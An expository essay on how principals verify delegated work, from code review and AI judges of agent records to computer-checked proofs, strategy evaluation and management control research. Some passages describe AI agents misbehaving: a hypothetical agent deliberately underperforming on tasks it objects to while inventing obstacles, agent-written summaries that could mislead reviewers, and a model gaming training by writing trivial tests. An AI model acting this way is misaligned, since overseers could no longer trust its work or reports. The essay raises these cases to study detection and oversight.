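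The harm comes later, for example when the furniture company has to withdraw a cot from sale. An engineer adds a rule to the database layer that hides recalled products, wrongly believing that every request passes through it. The catalogue goes on offering the cot, even though the engineer's change is also correct by itself.

Casserini and colleagues call this process "agentic entropy" and expect AI agents to make it worse, because an agent often sees only part of a project. An agent may also tidy up ugly code without knowing why it was there, for example by removing a delay that prevented a rare timing fault. Reviewers lose track of how the system works because it changes faster than they can follow. This is plausible, but the paper includes no experiment, so it doesn't show how often such drift happens or whether agents cause more of it than hurried people do.

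The database example is also easier to handle than it looks, because once someone has written the rule down, a program can reject any change that queries the database from elsewhere. The first part of Casserini and colleagues' own proposal is to give the agent's tools a machine-readable list of such rules. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) recommends this automatic enforcement first, then AI review for drift from intentions that nobody has yet turned into a rule, which are harder to check.

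Periodic reviews of the whole system can find such drift. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on a project built with an AI assistant, describes a team that tested every change and validated it on real data. A scheduled review of the whole system still found structural problems in the scoring code, which the team then consolidated. The team also began recording the assumptions behind each design decision, along with an event that should make them reconsider it. This is one project with no comparison, but such reviews add only modest work because a team can hold one every few weeks instead of at every change.

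Better diagrams of code changes might help too. *Rasoi* (Sahni, 2026) presents a tool that maps which components and connections an agent's edit has added, changed or removed. Sahni concludes that such tools are valuable mainly because they help developers feel confident in their own evaluation. But confident developers can still be wrong. An experiment with planted faults, like the ones Braz and colleagues ran on code reviewers, would show whether the maps also make developers more accurate.

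### Is it much dearer to find a fault late?

Faults that appear only when the parts come together are found late, and software engineers have long believed that late repairs cost far more. This belief comes first in Boehm and Basili's (2001) *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, which says that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is often 100 times as expensive as doing so during requirements and design. The list adds that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems. Good architecture can also reduce the ratio in large systems by confining most repairs to small, self-contained modules, another example of near-decomposability.

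Barry Boehm drew the best-known version of the cost curve in a 1981 textbook, using data from large systems at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs in the 1970s. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every later citation of the effect back to that book or related work. One table listed nine sources for the rising cost, but only Boehm's book used real project data, and four of the other entries were fictitious examples.

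Menzies and colleagues then looked for the effect in 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers had logged their working time in minutes, and recorded the stage at which each defect entered the project and the stage at which someone removed it. To estimate the cost of a defect, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it dealt with. The medians, in minutes per defect, were:

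| Where the fault began | Found in the first review | Found in integration testing | Found in system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Integration testing, where a team first runs the parts together, has the longest repair time in every row. This would make sense if faults between parts are harder to fix, but the times varied so much that none of these differences was statistically significant. The only significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes each to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Even among the slowest tenth of repairs, the largest increase was about threefold, whereas Boehm's curve for large projects rises a hundredfold before delivery.

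This is good evidence against a universal law, but it doesn't cover the cases where the law is most plausible. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, and the median team had six people. All the projects used the same development method, which includes careful early reviews. The data also stop before delivery, so they can't test Boehm and Basili's claim about what happens afterwards. Workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM had reported ratios above 100 for large projects, but without publishing the data.

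A fault can be quick to repair and still do great harm. Converting pounds to newtons takes one multiplication, which an engineer could have added in minutes the day before the Mars Climate Orbiter reached Mars. A day later, the same fix would have been too late to save the spacecraft. The data from the 171 projects suggest that the furniture company can leave some checking until the payments system is assembled without making repairs drastically harder, but it needs to finish that checking before real customers' money moves through the system.

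### What a judge loses when details disappear

Someone who judges a whole project rarely sees all of the work. A manager reads that "the migration succeeded" but doesn't see the hundreds of commands it took. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how much this matters for AI judges.

They took about 2,200 test cases from four existing benchmarks, each built on records of what AI agents had already done, with known right answers about how well the agents had behaved. They never reran an agent. Instead, they prepared matched views of the same work. One view showed the original record. Others hid part of it in one of three ways:

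- **Folding:** a single larger action replaced several tool calls and their results.
- **Delegation:** the judge could see that the agent had handed part of the work to a helper, but not how the helper did it.
- **Compaction:** a marker replaced the earlier history, and the most recent events stayed visible.

A final view restored the hidden material. Seven AI models judged every view, using four methods. Since the work never changed, any change in the verdict had to come from the view or the judge's inconsistency.

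Sheshanarayana and Goli call the survival of a correct verdict "verification transport". They counted only the verdicts that were right when the judge saw the original record, and measured

share lost = (right at first, but wrong or missing once details were hidden) ÷ (right at first)

| What was hidden | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details folded into a larger action | 13.4% | 17.7% | 31.0% |
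| Work behind a delegation | 13.2% | 17.7% | 30.9% |
| Earlier history | 12.2% | 8.0% | 20.3% |

(Rounding explains the small mismatches in the totals.)

Wrong verdicts are more worrying than missing ones. Two of the four methods told the judge to abstain when the evidence was insufficient, and they produced most of the missing verdicts. A judge that abstains because it can't see what happened has arguably done its job, and the principal knows to look further. The rate of wrong verdicts was about one in eight, regardless of how the details were hidden.

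The total losses can even give a misleading ranking of the methods. When details were folded away, judges that simply answered lost 16.4% of their correct verdicts, nearly all of which became wrong. Judges that audited their own first answer lost 49.3%, but only 9.4% became wrong, and the rest became abstentions. The first method looks three times as reliable by total losses, but it turned more correct verdicts into wrong ones.

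Hiding details also made judges more likely to approve a bad run, the more dangerous mistake, than to reject a good one. On the two benchmarks with a simple good-or-bad verdict, judges that just answered approved 41.3% of the runs with details hidden that they had correctly rejected after seeing the full record. They rejected only 6.6% of the runs they had correctly approved. A likely reason is that a bad run may contain only one or two bad actions, and hiding them leaves a record that looks normal.

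Restoring the hidden details recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had survived. In a smaller test with two models and two benchmarks, restoring the exact record recovered 74% to 83% of the lost verdicts, while restoring only the names of the actions recovered 34% to 54%. Asking the judge again with the details still hidden recovered 23% to 33%. Some of the losses therefore came from inconsistent judges and not from missing evidence, so the 31% somewhat overstates the effect of hiding details.

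The hidden sections also left little more than a marker, whereas a real progress report would summarize them. A good summary should preserve more correct verdicts. But the agent often writes the summary itself, and a flattering summary could mislead reviewers more than having no summary.

A principal should keep the full record and make it possible to open any part of a summary. Letting the judge decide when to look is not enough by itself. In one method, judges could request the hidden section and did so in 37% of cases. Hiding details still turned 17.5% of their correct verdicts into wrong ones, slightly more than the 15.8% for judges that simply answered. The comparison is rough because each method starts from a different set of correct verdicts, but judges apparently don't always know when they are missing something important.

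### Poor work with no fault to point at

Even a complete record may not reveal a problem if each piece of work looks like an honest failure. Suppose the furniture company's AI agent deliberately does poor work on a kind of task it objects to, such as timing how long support staff spend on each refund. It abandons working solutions and invents obstacles, so anyone who reads a single run sees an agent that tried and failed.

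The company could detect the problem by giving the agent matched coding tasks, some described as timing staff and others as timing the company's computers. Suppose the agent completes 10% of the staff tasks and 16% of the computer tasks. If a different agent shows no gap on the same tasks, the first agent's gap is probably not due to the staff tasks being harder.

A single failure would reveal almost nothing. The agent fails 90% of the items under the first description and 84% under the second, so failure is only about 1.07 times as likely under the first. By a rule of thumb for A/B tests, reliably detecting the difference between success rates of 10% and 16% takes about 500 items under each description, and more if items in the same task tend to succeed or fail together. A reviewer who read one run at a time could read hundreds, find each failure believable, and never see the pattern.

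The company could easily verify an open refusal and give the work to someone else, but the agent appears to be trying.

This kind of check works only at a level above the individual task, and someone has to guess which two groups to compare. If the agent held back only on Tuesdays, or only for one customer, comparing the two descriptions would not reveal it.

### A project that a small program can check

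So far, judging the whole has required more than approving the parts. Computer-checked proofs in mathematics are an important exception. Once a computer has checked every line, nobody has to read the reasoning to accept the result.

A person or an AI system writes every inference of such a proof in a formal language. A proof checker has a small core program with a fixed set of logical rules, and it accepts the proof only if every inference follows from them. Wherever one part of the proof relies on a result from another part, the core compares the exact statement of that result with how it is used. A mismatch like the one between pounds and newtons would stop the proof from passing. A longer proof takes more computer time, but the core stays the same size, so experts can inspect it once and rely on it for a proof of any length.

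The checker's verdict also doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. A careless agent, or one that wanted to cheat, would still have to get a false inference past the core. This removes most of the difficulties described above, including hidden details, because the core checks the proof itself rather than a summary.

People still have to decide whether the computer has proved what they meant. They need to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it depends on, and confirm that the proof assumes nothing it shouldn't. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, since the statement needs only positive whole numbers, addition and powers. But even there, leaving out the word "positive" would make the statement false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³.

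The classification of finite simple groups requires more from the reader. These groups are the building blocks of all finite symmetries, and according to the theorem, each one either belongs to one of several known infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages across hundreds of journal articles. A reader of a computer-checked version could skip all of the reasoning but would have to understand how it defines each family and exception, because with a wrong definition, the proof could be valid but prove a different theorem. People who skim can also misread formal languages. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, because that type has no negatives.

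The human proof also shows how long a fault can survive expert reading. Mathematicians announced the classification as complete in the early 1980s, but the part about "quasithin" groups had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004. The theorem was true despite the gap, whereas in the case of the refund button and the bank module, both parts were right but the result was wrong.

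Some of this applies to ordinary software. Some programming languages let engineers attach units to numbers, and they reject a program that passes pound-seconds where newton-seconds belong. The furniture company could also prove that its payments system never refunds more than a customer has paid, however many features the system has. But someone would first have to define "paid". If the definition counts gift cards as bank card payments, the proof will succeed even though the system still pays out cash for gift cards.

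## Can anyone tell a good strategy from a lucky one?

A proof that the payments system never refunds more than a customer has paid can't show that the company was right to build it. According to the two-page strategy memo, building it was the right choice and would make payments cheaper over five years without losing sales.

The company could judge the decision by its results, but these take years to arrive, and by then a recession or a new competitor may have affected them more than the decision did. The company faces such a choice only every few years, so it has few similar cases to learn from. It also never finds out what would have happened if it had kept the outside provider. Even with all that information, the owners might disagree about whether the decision was good, because one wanted lower costs and another wanted independence from the provider.

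### How long a track record needs to be

A board that can't judge one strategy might hope to judge the strategist, by the share of past decisions that turned out right. Suppose a good strategist is right 60% of the time and someone who guesses is right 50% of the time. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for the number of decisions it takes to tell them apart:

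*N* = ((*z*₁ · √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))²

*p*₀ is the guesser's success rate and *p*₁ the good strategist's. Setting *z*₁ to 1.645 limits the chance of mistaking a guesser for a good strategist to 5%, and setting *z*₂ to 0.842 gives an 80% chance of recognising a good one. So

*N* = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.1)² ≈ 153

Someone who makes one decision a day could build up that record of about 150 decisions in five months, but at one decision a year it would take 150 years. A strategist who is right 70% of the time needs 37 decisions to be distinguished from a guesser. Even one who is never wrong needs five, because a guesser has a 1 in 16 chance of getting the first four right.

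The formula assumes that the decisions are independent and matter equally, which is rarely true of strategy. Building payments in-house affects whom the company hires and what it can build next, so several later decisions may succeed or fail together. An investor can be wrong most of the time and still do very well from a few large successes.

Boards also tend to look for strategists who have already succeeded, which makes luck harder to rule out. Suppose 1,000 strategists each make ten decisions. A hundred of them are right 60% of the time, and the other 900 guess, with a 50% chance of being right each time. About 17 of the good strategists and 49 of the guessers will get at least eight right, so about three quarters of the impressive records belong to guessers.

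Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, used data on US companies from 1965 to 2008 to work out how long a company must perform well before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In their model of chance, a company's rank in one year depends on its rank the year before, so a lucky company that is no better than the rest can stay near the top for longer than it would if each year were a separate coin toss.

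### Judging a decision by its result

A board could judge the reasoning in the memo instead of the result, but people find it hard to ignore a result once they know it.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but killed 8% of patients. His doctor decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. They knew the odds in both versions, so they could learn nothing new from the result about whether the doctor had chosen well.

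Baron and Hershey later asked eight of the students whether results should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven had given higher ratings to the decisions that turned out well. The four students who believed they had ignored the results were all wrong.

In another experiment, the students also learned what the rejected option would have produced, which a board never does. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, the students rated the choice to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They rated the choice to take the $200 at 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. A board that could see the alternative's outcome would know more about its strategy, but it could then judge the strategist unfairly by that outcome as well as by the actual one.

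The medical experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated part of it with 692 people online and found the same bias. Each person saw only one version of the heart operation, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, though the two ranges are hard to compare exactly because the designs differed. The bias also appeared among people who said that results shouldn't count.

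Results deserve some weight when the decision-maker knew things that the judge doesn't. Baron and Hershey accept this, especially where decision-makers have a motive to mislead the judge about what they knew. A board that can't tell what an adviser or an AI agent knew has good reason to look at how the advice turned out. The board should probably also write down its opinion of the memo before the results come in, so that it can compare them with an unbiased judgement.

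### How much is due to the chief executive?

Researchers can pool the records of thousands of companies, which no board can do, but they still disagree about how much of a company's performance to credit to its chief executive. The usual method starts with the variation in return on assets, which is profit as a percentage of what a company owns. Researchers remove the part explained by the year, the industry and the company itself. They then credit chief executives with any remaining variation that coincides with a change in who holds the job.

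Fitza (2014), in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, objected that this method counts luck as part of the executives' effect. Even if a company's profits rise and fall at random, its average under one executive will differ from its average under the next. In real data, Fitza found that the method attributed 17.7% of the variation to executives. He then replaced the companies' results with random numbers, which executives could not have influenced, and repeated the analysis 100 times. The method still attributed an average of 13.3% of the variation to them. Fitza concluded that an executive effect of only 3.9% to 5.0% could be clearly distinguished from chance.

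Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, repeated the analysis and found a CEO effect of 18.0% in real data and 11.0% in random data. Their sample had 3,627 executives at 1,399 companies, so the method had 2,228 extra averages to fit to 20,348 yearly results. That alone should produce an effect of about 2,228 ÷ 20,348, or 10.9%, in random data. A standard correction for the number of averages reduced the effect to zero in the random data but left 13.0% in the real data.

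Quigley and Graffin preferred multilevel modelling, which estimates how much executives vary instead of fitting a separate average to each one. With this method, the estimated effect was 21.8% in the real data and 0.1% in the random data.

This answers the statistical part of Fitza's objection, but not the possibility that luck lasts for an executive's whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited General Motors' recall of faulty ignition switches. They argue that such events hide real differences between executives as often as they create false ones, so the errors should cancel out over a large sample. That seems wrong, because good and bad luck cancel in an average, but the chief-executive effect is a variance, and independent sources of variance add up. If skill has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and luck has one of 4, the observed standard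 deviation will be 5, since 3² + 4² = 5², and luck will account for 64% of the variance.

Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the effect of leadership is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever technique researchers use. The most recent evidence leans the same way. Shimao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the CEO Effect Through a Machine Learning Lens*, found that across 1,245 companies and 1,779 executives, knowing who the chief executive was did not substantially improve their models' predictions about new data. Executives could still matter, since a few years of data on each one is little for a model to learn from. But a board that wants to predict an executive's future performance from their record has the same limited data.

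Even if the highest of these estimates is right, a board would need years of results to judge an executive. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model, executives differ by about 3.7 points of return on assets, while unexplained variation moves a company's result by about 5.7 points from one year to the next. So if a board compares executives by one year's results, only about 30% of the variance comes from differences between executives. With five-year averages, the share rises to about 68%, if the unexplained part is independent each year. The sample averages only 5.6 years per executive, so many would have left before the board could judge them well. These figures cover everything an executive does, and any single strategy is only part of that.

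### Research ideas on paper and in practice

People rarely carry out many plans and compare the results with what experts thought of them beforehand. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford did this with research ideas. Choosing an idea to pursue is a small strategic decision, and three months is enough to see how it turns out.

For the first experiment, described in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Some wrote research proposals, and others rated those proposals alongside ones written by an AI system. There were 49 proposals of each kind, according to *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests. The team evened out the writing style, and the raters, who didn't know who had written what, judged the AI's ideas to be more novel.

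The second experiment put some of the ideas into practice. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. They could adjust details such as the choice of data but not the central method. Each spent about 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, and 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores out of 10 were:

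| | Human ideas: on paper → carried out | AI ideas: on paper → carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | 5.78 → 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | 5.65 → 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | 6.00 → 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | 5.38 → 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure. They finished slightly behind, but with so few projects, that difference could be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for their larger drop in scores. *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that carrying out an idea also tests the skill of whoever does it, but reviewers rated the two groups about equally on the quality of their code and how faithfully they had followed the original idea.

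An idea's score on paper also poorly predicted its score after testing. The correlation between the two overall scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. With about twenty ideas in each group, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, the experts knew the field and were judging prompting techniques that one person could test in three months, and most business strategies are harder to judge than that.

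The reviewers' comments suggest why the scores changed. When judging proposals, reviewers often assumed that the method would work and asked whether it would be interesting if it did. Once there were results, they noticed missing comparisons, heavy computing requirements and methods that did no better than simple alternatives. Some AI proposals had also impressed reviewers by promising studies with native speakers or other experts, but the people carrying out the ideas used cheaper automatic ratings instead. Leaving out the six affected ideas didn't change the conclusion.

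Experts may do no better when they compare two plans directly. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed 25 experts descriptions of 45 pairs of published ideas and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. Five experts voted on each pair, and the majority was right 48.9% of the time. With only 45 pairs, the true rate could be from 34% to 63%, so the panels may have had some skill.

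Wen and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same pairs. They had trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, and it could look up older papers. It got 64.4% right, and 77% on a larger set. Without that training, leading models did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports similar success with a much smaller model, which got 77.1% right after training on past results. GPT-5 got 61.1% right without such training, and newer models may need less of it.

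Judging plans on paper can be learned, at least where thousands of similar plans have known scores. The furniture company doesn't have 6,000 earlier payment decisions, let alone a record of how both options turned out each time.

### What a principal can judge well

In some respects a strategy is easier to judge than the work that carries it out. The board can read the whole memo, but none of its members could read the payments system's code. The memo uses the board's terms and concerns goals that the owners know better than any engineer or AI agent. If the memo assumes the owners would accept two years of lower profits, they can immediately say whether that is true. Someone reviewing the refund button's code often can't tell why the author made a change.

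This may be partly why Claude Code users reject its plans far more often than its permission requests. They can compare a plan with what they want, but that doesn't mean they can tell which plans will work.

For that, the company can commit itself in stages. Suppose the payments system would cost £1.5 million and save £3 million if it succeeds, with a 40% chance of success. On average the company would lose £300,000, since 0.4 × 3 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the board should refuse. But suppose the first £150,000 pays for a trial that handles 5% of orders. Such a trial might pass 80% of systems that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. If the company spends the other £1.35 million only after a pass, the average result in millions of pounds is

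−0.15 + (0.4 × 0.8 × 1.65) − (0.6 × 0.2 × 1.35) ≈ 0.22

The plan is now worth trying, with an average gain of about £220,000. A pass also raises the chance of success from 40% to 73%, so the board has much better evidence for its larger decision.

The trial helps only if the board acts on it. People who have spent months on a project can usually find a reason why a bad result doesn't count. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) presents a test in which AI-written research proposals must include the smallest useful experiment, the result that would refute the idea, and a rule, set in advance, for what to do next. The payments memo could do the same, for example by committing the company to stop if the trial costs more per order than the old provider or if more than one payment in 10,000 fails to match the bank's records. The board could then check the trial against a specification and would have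 less room to change its standards once it knows the result.

When early tests need few resources, they can also provide the repetition that strategy normally lacks. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose ideas for training other models, code them and run the experiments automatically. Each round tested 50 or 80 ideas, and the results guided the next round. Within ten rounds, the search raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best solution from a class of Stanford students. On a second task, it cut the time needed to train a model from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

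Tests like these can also distort the choice of plans. When Si and colleagues used the results as rewards to train the model that proposed ideas, the average idea improved but the best ideas did not, because the model settled on a few that were easy to carry out. Each experiment had a fixed time limit, so an idea that needed longer to work would have looked like a failure. Similarly, a company that judges strategies after three months will probably favour those that produce results by then.

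A trial of the payments strategy can show whether the engineers can build the system, roughly what each payment costs and whether customers abandon their orders. It shows much less about the fifth year, when the provider may have cut its fees or the engineers who understand the system may have left. Some strategies, such as buying a competitor, are also hard to try on a small scale. No trial can settle whether the owners should value independence over cost, although they can decide that themselves.

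The company mostly can't see what would have happened if it had chosen differently. It could leave a tenth of its orders with the old provider and compare the costs every year. But it can't compare the payments system with the faster delivery its engineers could have worked on instead, because they could do only one of the two that year.

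## What do managers check when they delegate?

Companies delegated work they couldn't fully judge long before AI agents existed, and management researchers have studied how they cope. An influential scheme comes from Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*. It sets out when managers can use process checks and outcome checks. Watching people helps only if the manager knows which actions lead to a good result, and checking results helps only if someone can measure them. Ouchi gave an example of each combination:

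| | The manager knows how to do the work | The manager doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Results are measurable | Check either (the Apollo moon programme) | Check results (a fashion boutique) |
| Results are hard to measure | Check behaviour (a tin-can factory) | Rely on selection and shared values (a research laboratory) |

A boutique owner can't write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but can see how much each buyer had to mark down unsold dresses. NASA could check both behaviour and results, since engineers knew every step of the flight and anyone could see whether the capsule came back. It had hundreds of controllers monitor every step because even one failure would have been too damaging. In a research laboratory, nobody can write rules for making discoveries, and it may take fifty years to tell whether a discovery was valuable. The laboratory therefore hires people whose long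 training has taught them to care about good research, and maintains those values through customs such as seminars. Ouchi called this "clan" control.

The tin cans are an odd example because anyone can inspect a can. A better example might be a rule that support staff must confirm a caller's identity before discussing an order. A manager can hear whether staff asked the right questions, but customers whose details went to a stranger may never find out.

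The refund command belongs with the moon programme because a reviewer knows what a correct command looks like and can also look up the payment afterwards. The refund button is closer to the boutique, because engineers could write it in many ways but tests show fairly well whether it works. The payments system is harder to place because matching the bank's records every night measures part of the result, but not whether engineers will still be able to change the code in three years. The strategy belongs with the research laboratory. As work becomes larger and more abstract, managers tend to lose the rules for doing it before they lose the ability to measure it.

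Ouchi argued that a company can tolerate employees with different aims if it measures their work precisely, and can tolerate vague measurement if they share its aims. Shared values take years to build and don't survive high staff turnover. An organization that relies on them, which Ouchi called a clan, can also go far off course before anyone corrects it.

A company can avoid much of this supervision by buying from outsiders. Ouchi studied a parts business where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year, while about 1,400 people worked in the warehouse that stored and shipped them. He attributed the difference largely to competitive bidding, which lets a buyer compare prices without knowing how a supplier makes the part. The headcounts are weak evidence, since packing boxes is physical work and the suppliers had their own supervisors. But the argument applies to the furniture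 company, which can judge its outside payments provider mainly by price and service. If it builds the system in-house, it will have to check much of the work that the provider checks now.

### A test in a shopping centre

Shops can pay sales staff for their time or for what they sell. Eisenhardt (1985), in *Control*, used this choice to test part of Ouchi's scheme at 54 shops in a Californian shopping centre. Thirty-three paid a salary or hourly rate, which makes sense if a manager can see whether staff are doing the job properly. The other 21 paid commission, which rewards results.

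Eisenhardt measured how "programmable" each job was, meaning how fully someone could specify the right behaviour in advance. Working a till is highly programmable, while advising someone on a camera is not. The measures included how much service the staff gave, how long they spent on each sale and how much training they needed.

As Ouchi's scheme predicts, shops with less programmable jobs were more likely to pay commission, and job programmability was the strongest predictor. Salaries were more common where supervisors could easily watch staff and where commission was expensive to administer. A rule based on all the factors classified 45 of the 54 shops correctly, or 83%. Guessing "salary" every time would have been right for 61% of them. Eisenhardt tested the rule on the same shops she used to create it, so it would probably do less well elsewhere.

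Another possible explanation is that someone who spends half an hour with each customer has more influence over the sale than someone at a till, so commission may be more worthwhile even if the manager can see everything. The study also left out selection and shared values, because sales staff changed jobs too often for these to matter much. It therefore supports Ouchi's account of the more measurable kinds of work, but doesn't test clan control.

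Eisenhardt added two points from economics. A principal can buy more information about behaviour, for example by hiring supervisors or installing an accounting system, so the task alone doesn't determine what a manager can see. And people paid for results bear risks they don't control. A manager whose pay depended on the savings from the payments system could lose money because of a recession.

### How long before anyone notices?

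Elliott Jaques, a psychologist who advised a British maker of metal parts, proposed measuring the responsibility in a job by its "time-span of discretion". In his original 1956 version, this was the longest someone could do slightly substandard work before a superior could tell.

Laner, Crossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, repeat Jaques's example of a clerk who checks invoices. The clerk's manager can't say at first how many invoices a day would be too few, so an analyst suggests numbers, such as one, a thousand, five and fifty, until the manager settles on 30 to 35. A clerk who is just below standard, at 28 or 29 a day, checks about 285 invoices in two working weeks instead of at least 300. The manager may just notice the shortfall by then, but will need another week or two to be sure, so the time-span is about four working weeks.

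By the 1960s Jaques was using a quicker method, which measured a job by the planned length of its longest task. *Classification of Jobs into Levels of Work* (Jordan, Mills and colleagues, 1992) describes the seven levels in Jaques's scheme. The lowest level has a span of three months or less, and the spans rise through 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 years to 50 years or more at the top.

Laner and colleagues tried the technique in several Californian factories. Different analysts got different answers for low-level jobs, where the method should have been easiest to apply. For senior jobs, the result could depend on whether anyone mentioned a single long task. Jaques had described a plant manager with projects of two, three and five years, but Laner and colleagues found no task in running a plant that took longer than about a year and a half. An analyst who missed the five-year project and recorded a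 year and a half would underestimate the time-span by 70%.

Despite these problems, Laner and colleagues considered the method valuable for senior jobs, which had no better measure. *Felt Fair Pay of Small to Medium-Sized Enterprise Owners* (Carraher and Carraher, 2005) cites research from 1971 that found a correlation of 0.86 between time-span and the pay people considered fair. It also notes that other researchers found time-span hard to measure. The correlation suggests that time-span tracks something people recognise as responsibility, but it doesn't show that work with a longer span is harder to judge.

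The quicker method is also less useful for studying verification, because the planned length of a task matters less here than the original question of how long poor work can go unnoticed. A five-year project may visibly fail in its third month, while a one-day change to the payments code may contain a fault that nobody sees for years.

Laner and colleagues also noticed that managers rarely discover slightly substandard work by reviewing it. More often, they learn of it when customers complain, another department reports delays or products come back for repair. Many of the people who verify work in a company are therefore the people who have to use it. The furniture company's accountants may find a fault in the refund button before its reviewers do, because the totals don't match.

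### When only part of the job counts

Measuring one part of a job well can make the rest of it worse. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses a mathematical model to explain why companies may pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

Suppose an engineer divides a 40-hour week between building features, which the company can count, and preventing faults, which it can't. Neither is worth much without the other, so let the value of the week in pounds be

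100 × √(hours spent building × hours spent preventing faults)

On a fixed salary, the engineer gains nothing by favouring either task, so they split the week evenly, as the company asked. The week is worth 100 × √(20 × 20) = £2,000. The company then offers a bonus of £10 for each hour's worth of features. The engineer works ten extra hours and moves 15 hours from preventing faults to building features. The week is now worth 100 × √(45 × 5) = £1,500, which is £500 less than before, and the company owes a £450 bonus.

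The bonus does harm because both tasks compete for the same person's time. The company could instead split the tasks between two people, with a bonus for the one who builds features and a fixed salary for the one who looks for faults. Training an AI model can create the same conflict, as when the model in Google DeepMind's programming experiment learned to write trivial tests.

### Answering for the method or the result

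Psychologists have also studied what happens when people expect to justify either how they made a decision or how it turned out. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Simonson and Staw had students put marketing money into one of a brewery's products, told them it had sold poorly, and gave them a second budget to divide. Students who expected someone to evaluate their decision process put less into the failing product than those who expected to answer for the results. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found that accountability for the process improved some aspects of judgement, while accountability for outcomes didn't help and sometimes made judgements less consistent.

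These were short laboratory tasks that gave people little chance to learn from their results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, ran a much longer experiment, in which more than 1,000 people forecast world events for ten months. The researchers randomly assigned them to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Those who answered for their accuracy made better forecasts than those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But people who answered for their reasoning shared knowledge more effectively, which helped others. People who answered for both made more accurate forecasts than those who answered only for their reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those who answered only for their accuracy.

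The forecasters probably benefited from outcome accountability because they received many verdicts and could adjust. Support staff who handle hundreds of refunds can learn the same way. But someone who proposes a payments strategy gets one verdict after several years, and may keep spending on a failing project to avoid a bad verdict. This favors checking the process at the strategic level, although Ouchi's scheme implies that nobody there knows the right process. Even without knowing the full process, the board can ask whether the memo covers alternatives and what evidence would change the plan.

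### Who really decides?

A board can have the right to reject a plan without knowing enough to use that right well. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In its model, a principal and an agent each try to find out which project is best. If the principal finds out, the principal chooses. If only the agent does, the principal approves the agent's proposal, because it is better than nothing on average, while a blind choice could be disastrous.

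Suppose the furniture company's board learns enough to form its own view on 20% of technical decisions, while the engineers know the best option 90% of the time. The board formally makes every decision, but in practice it chooses in 20% of cases and the engineers choose in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the other 8%, nobody knows enough to act.

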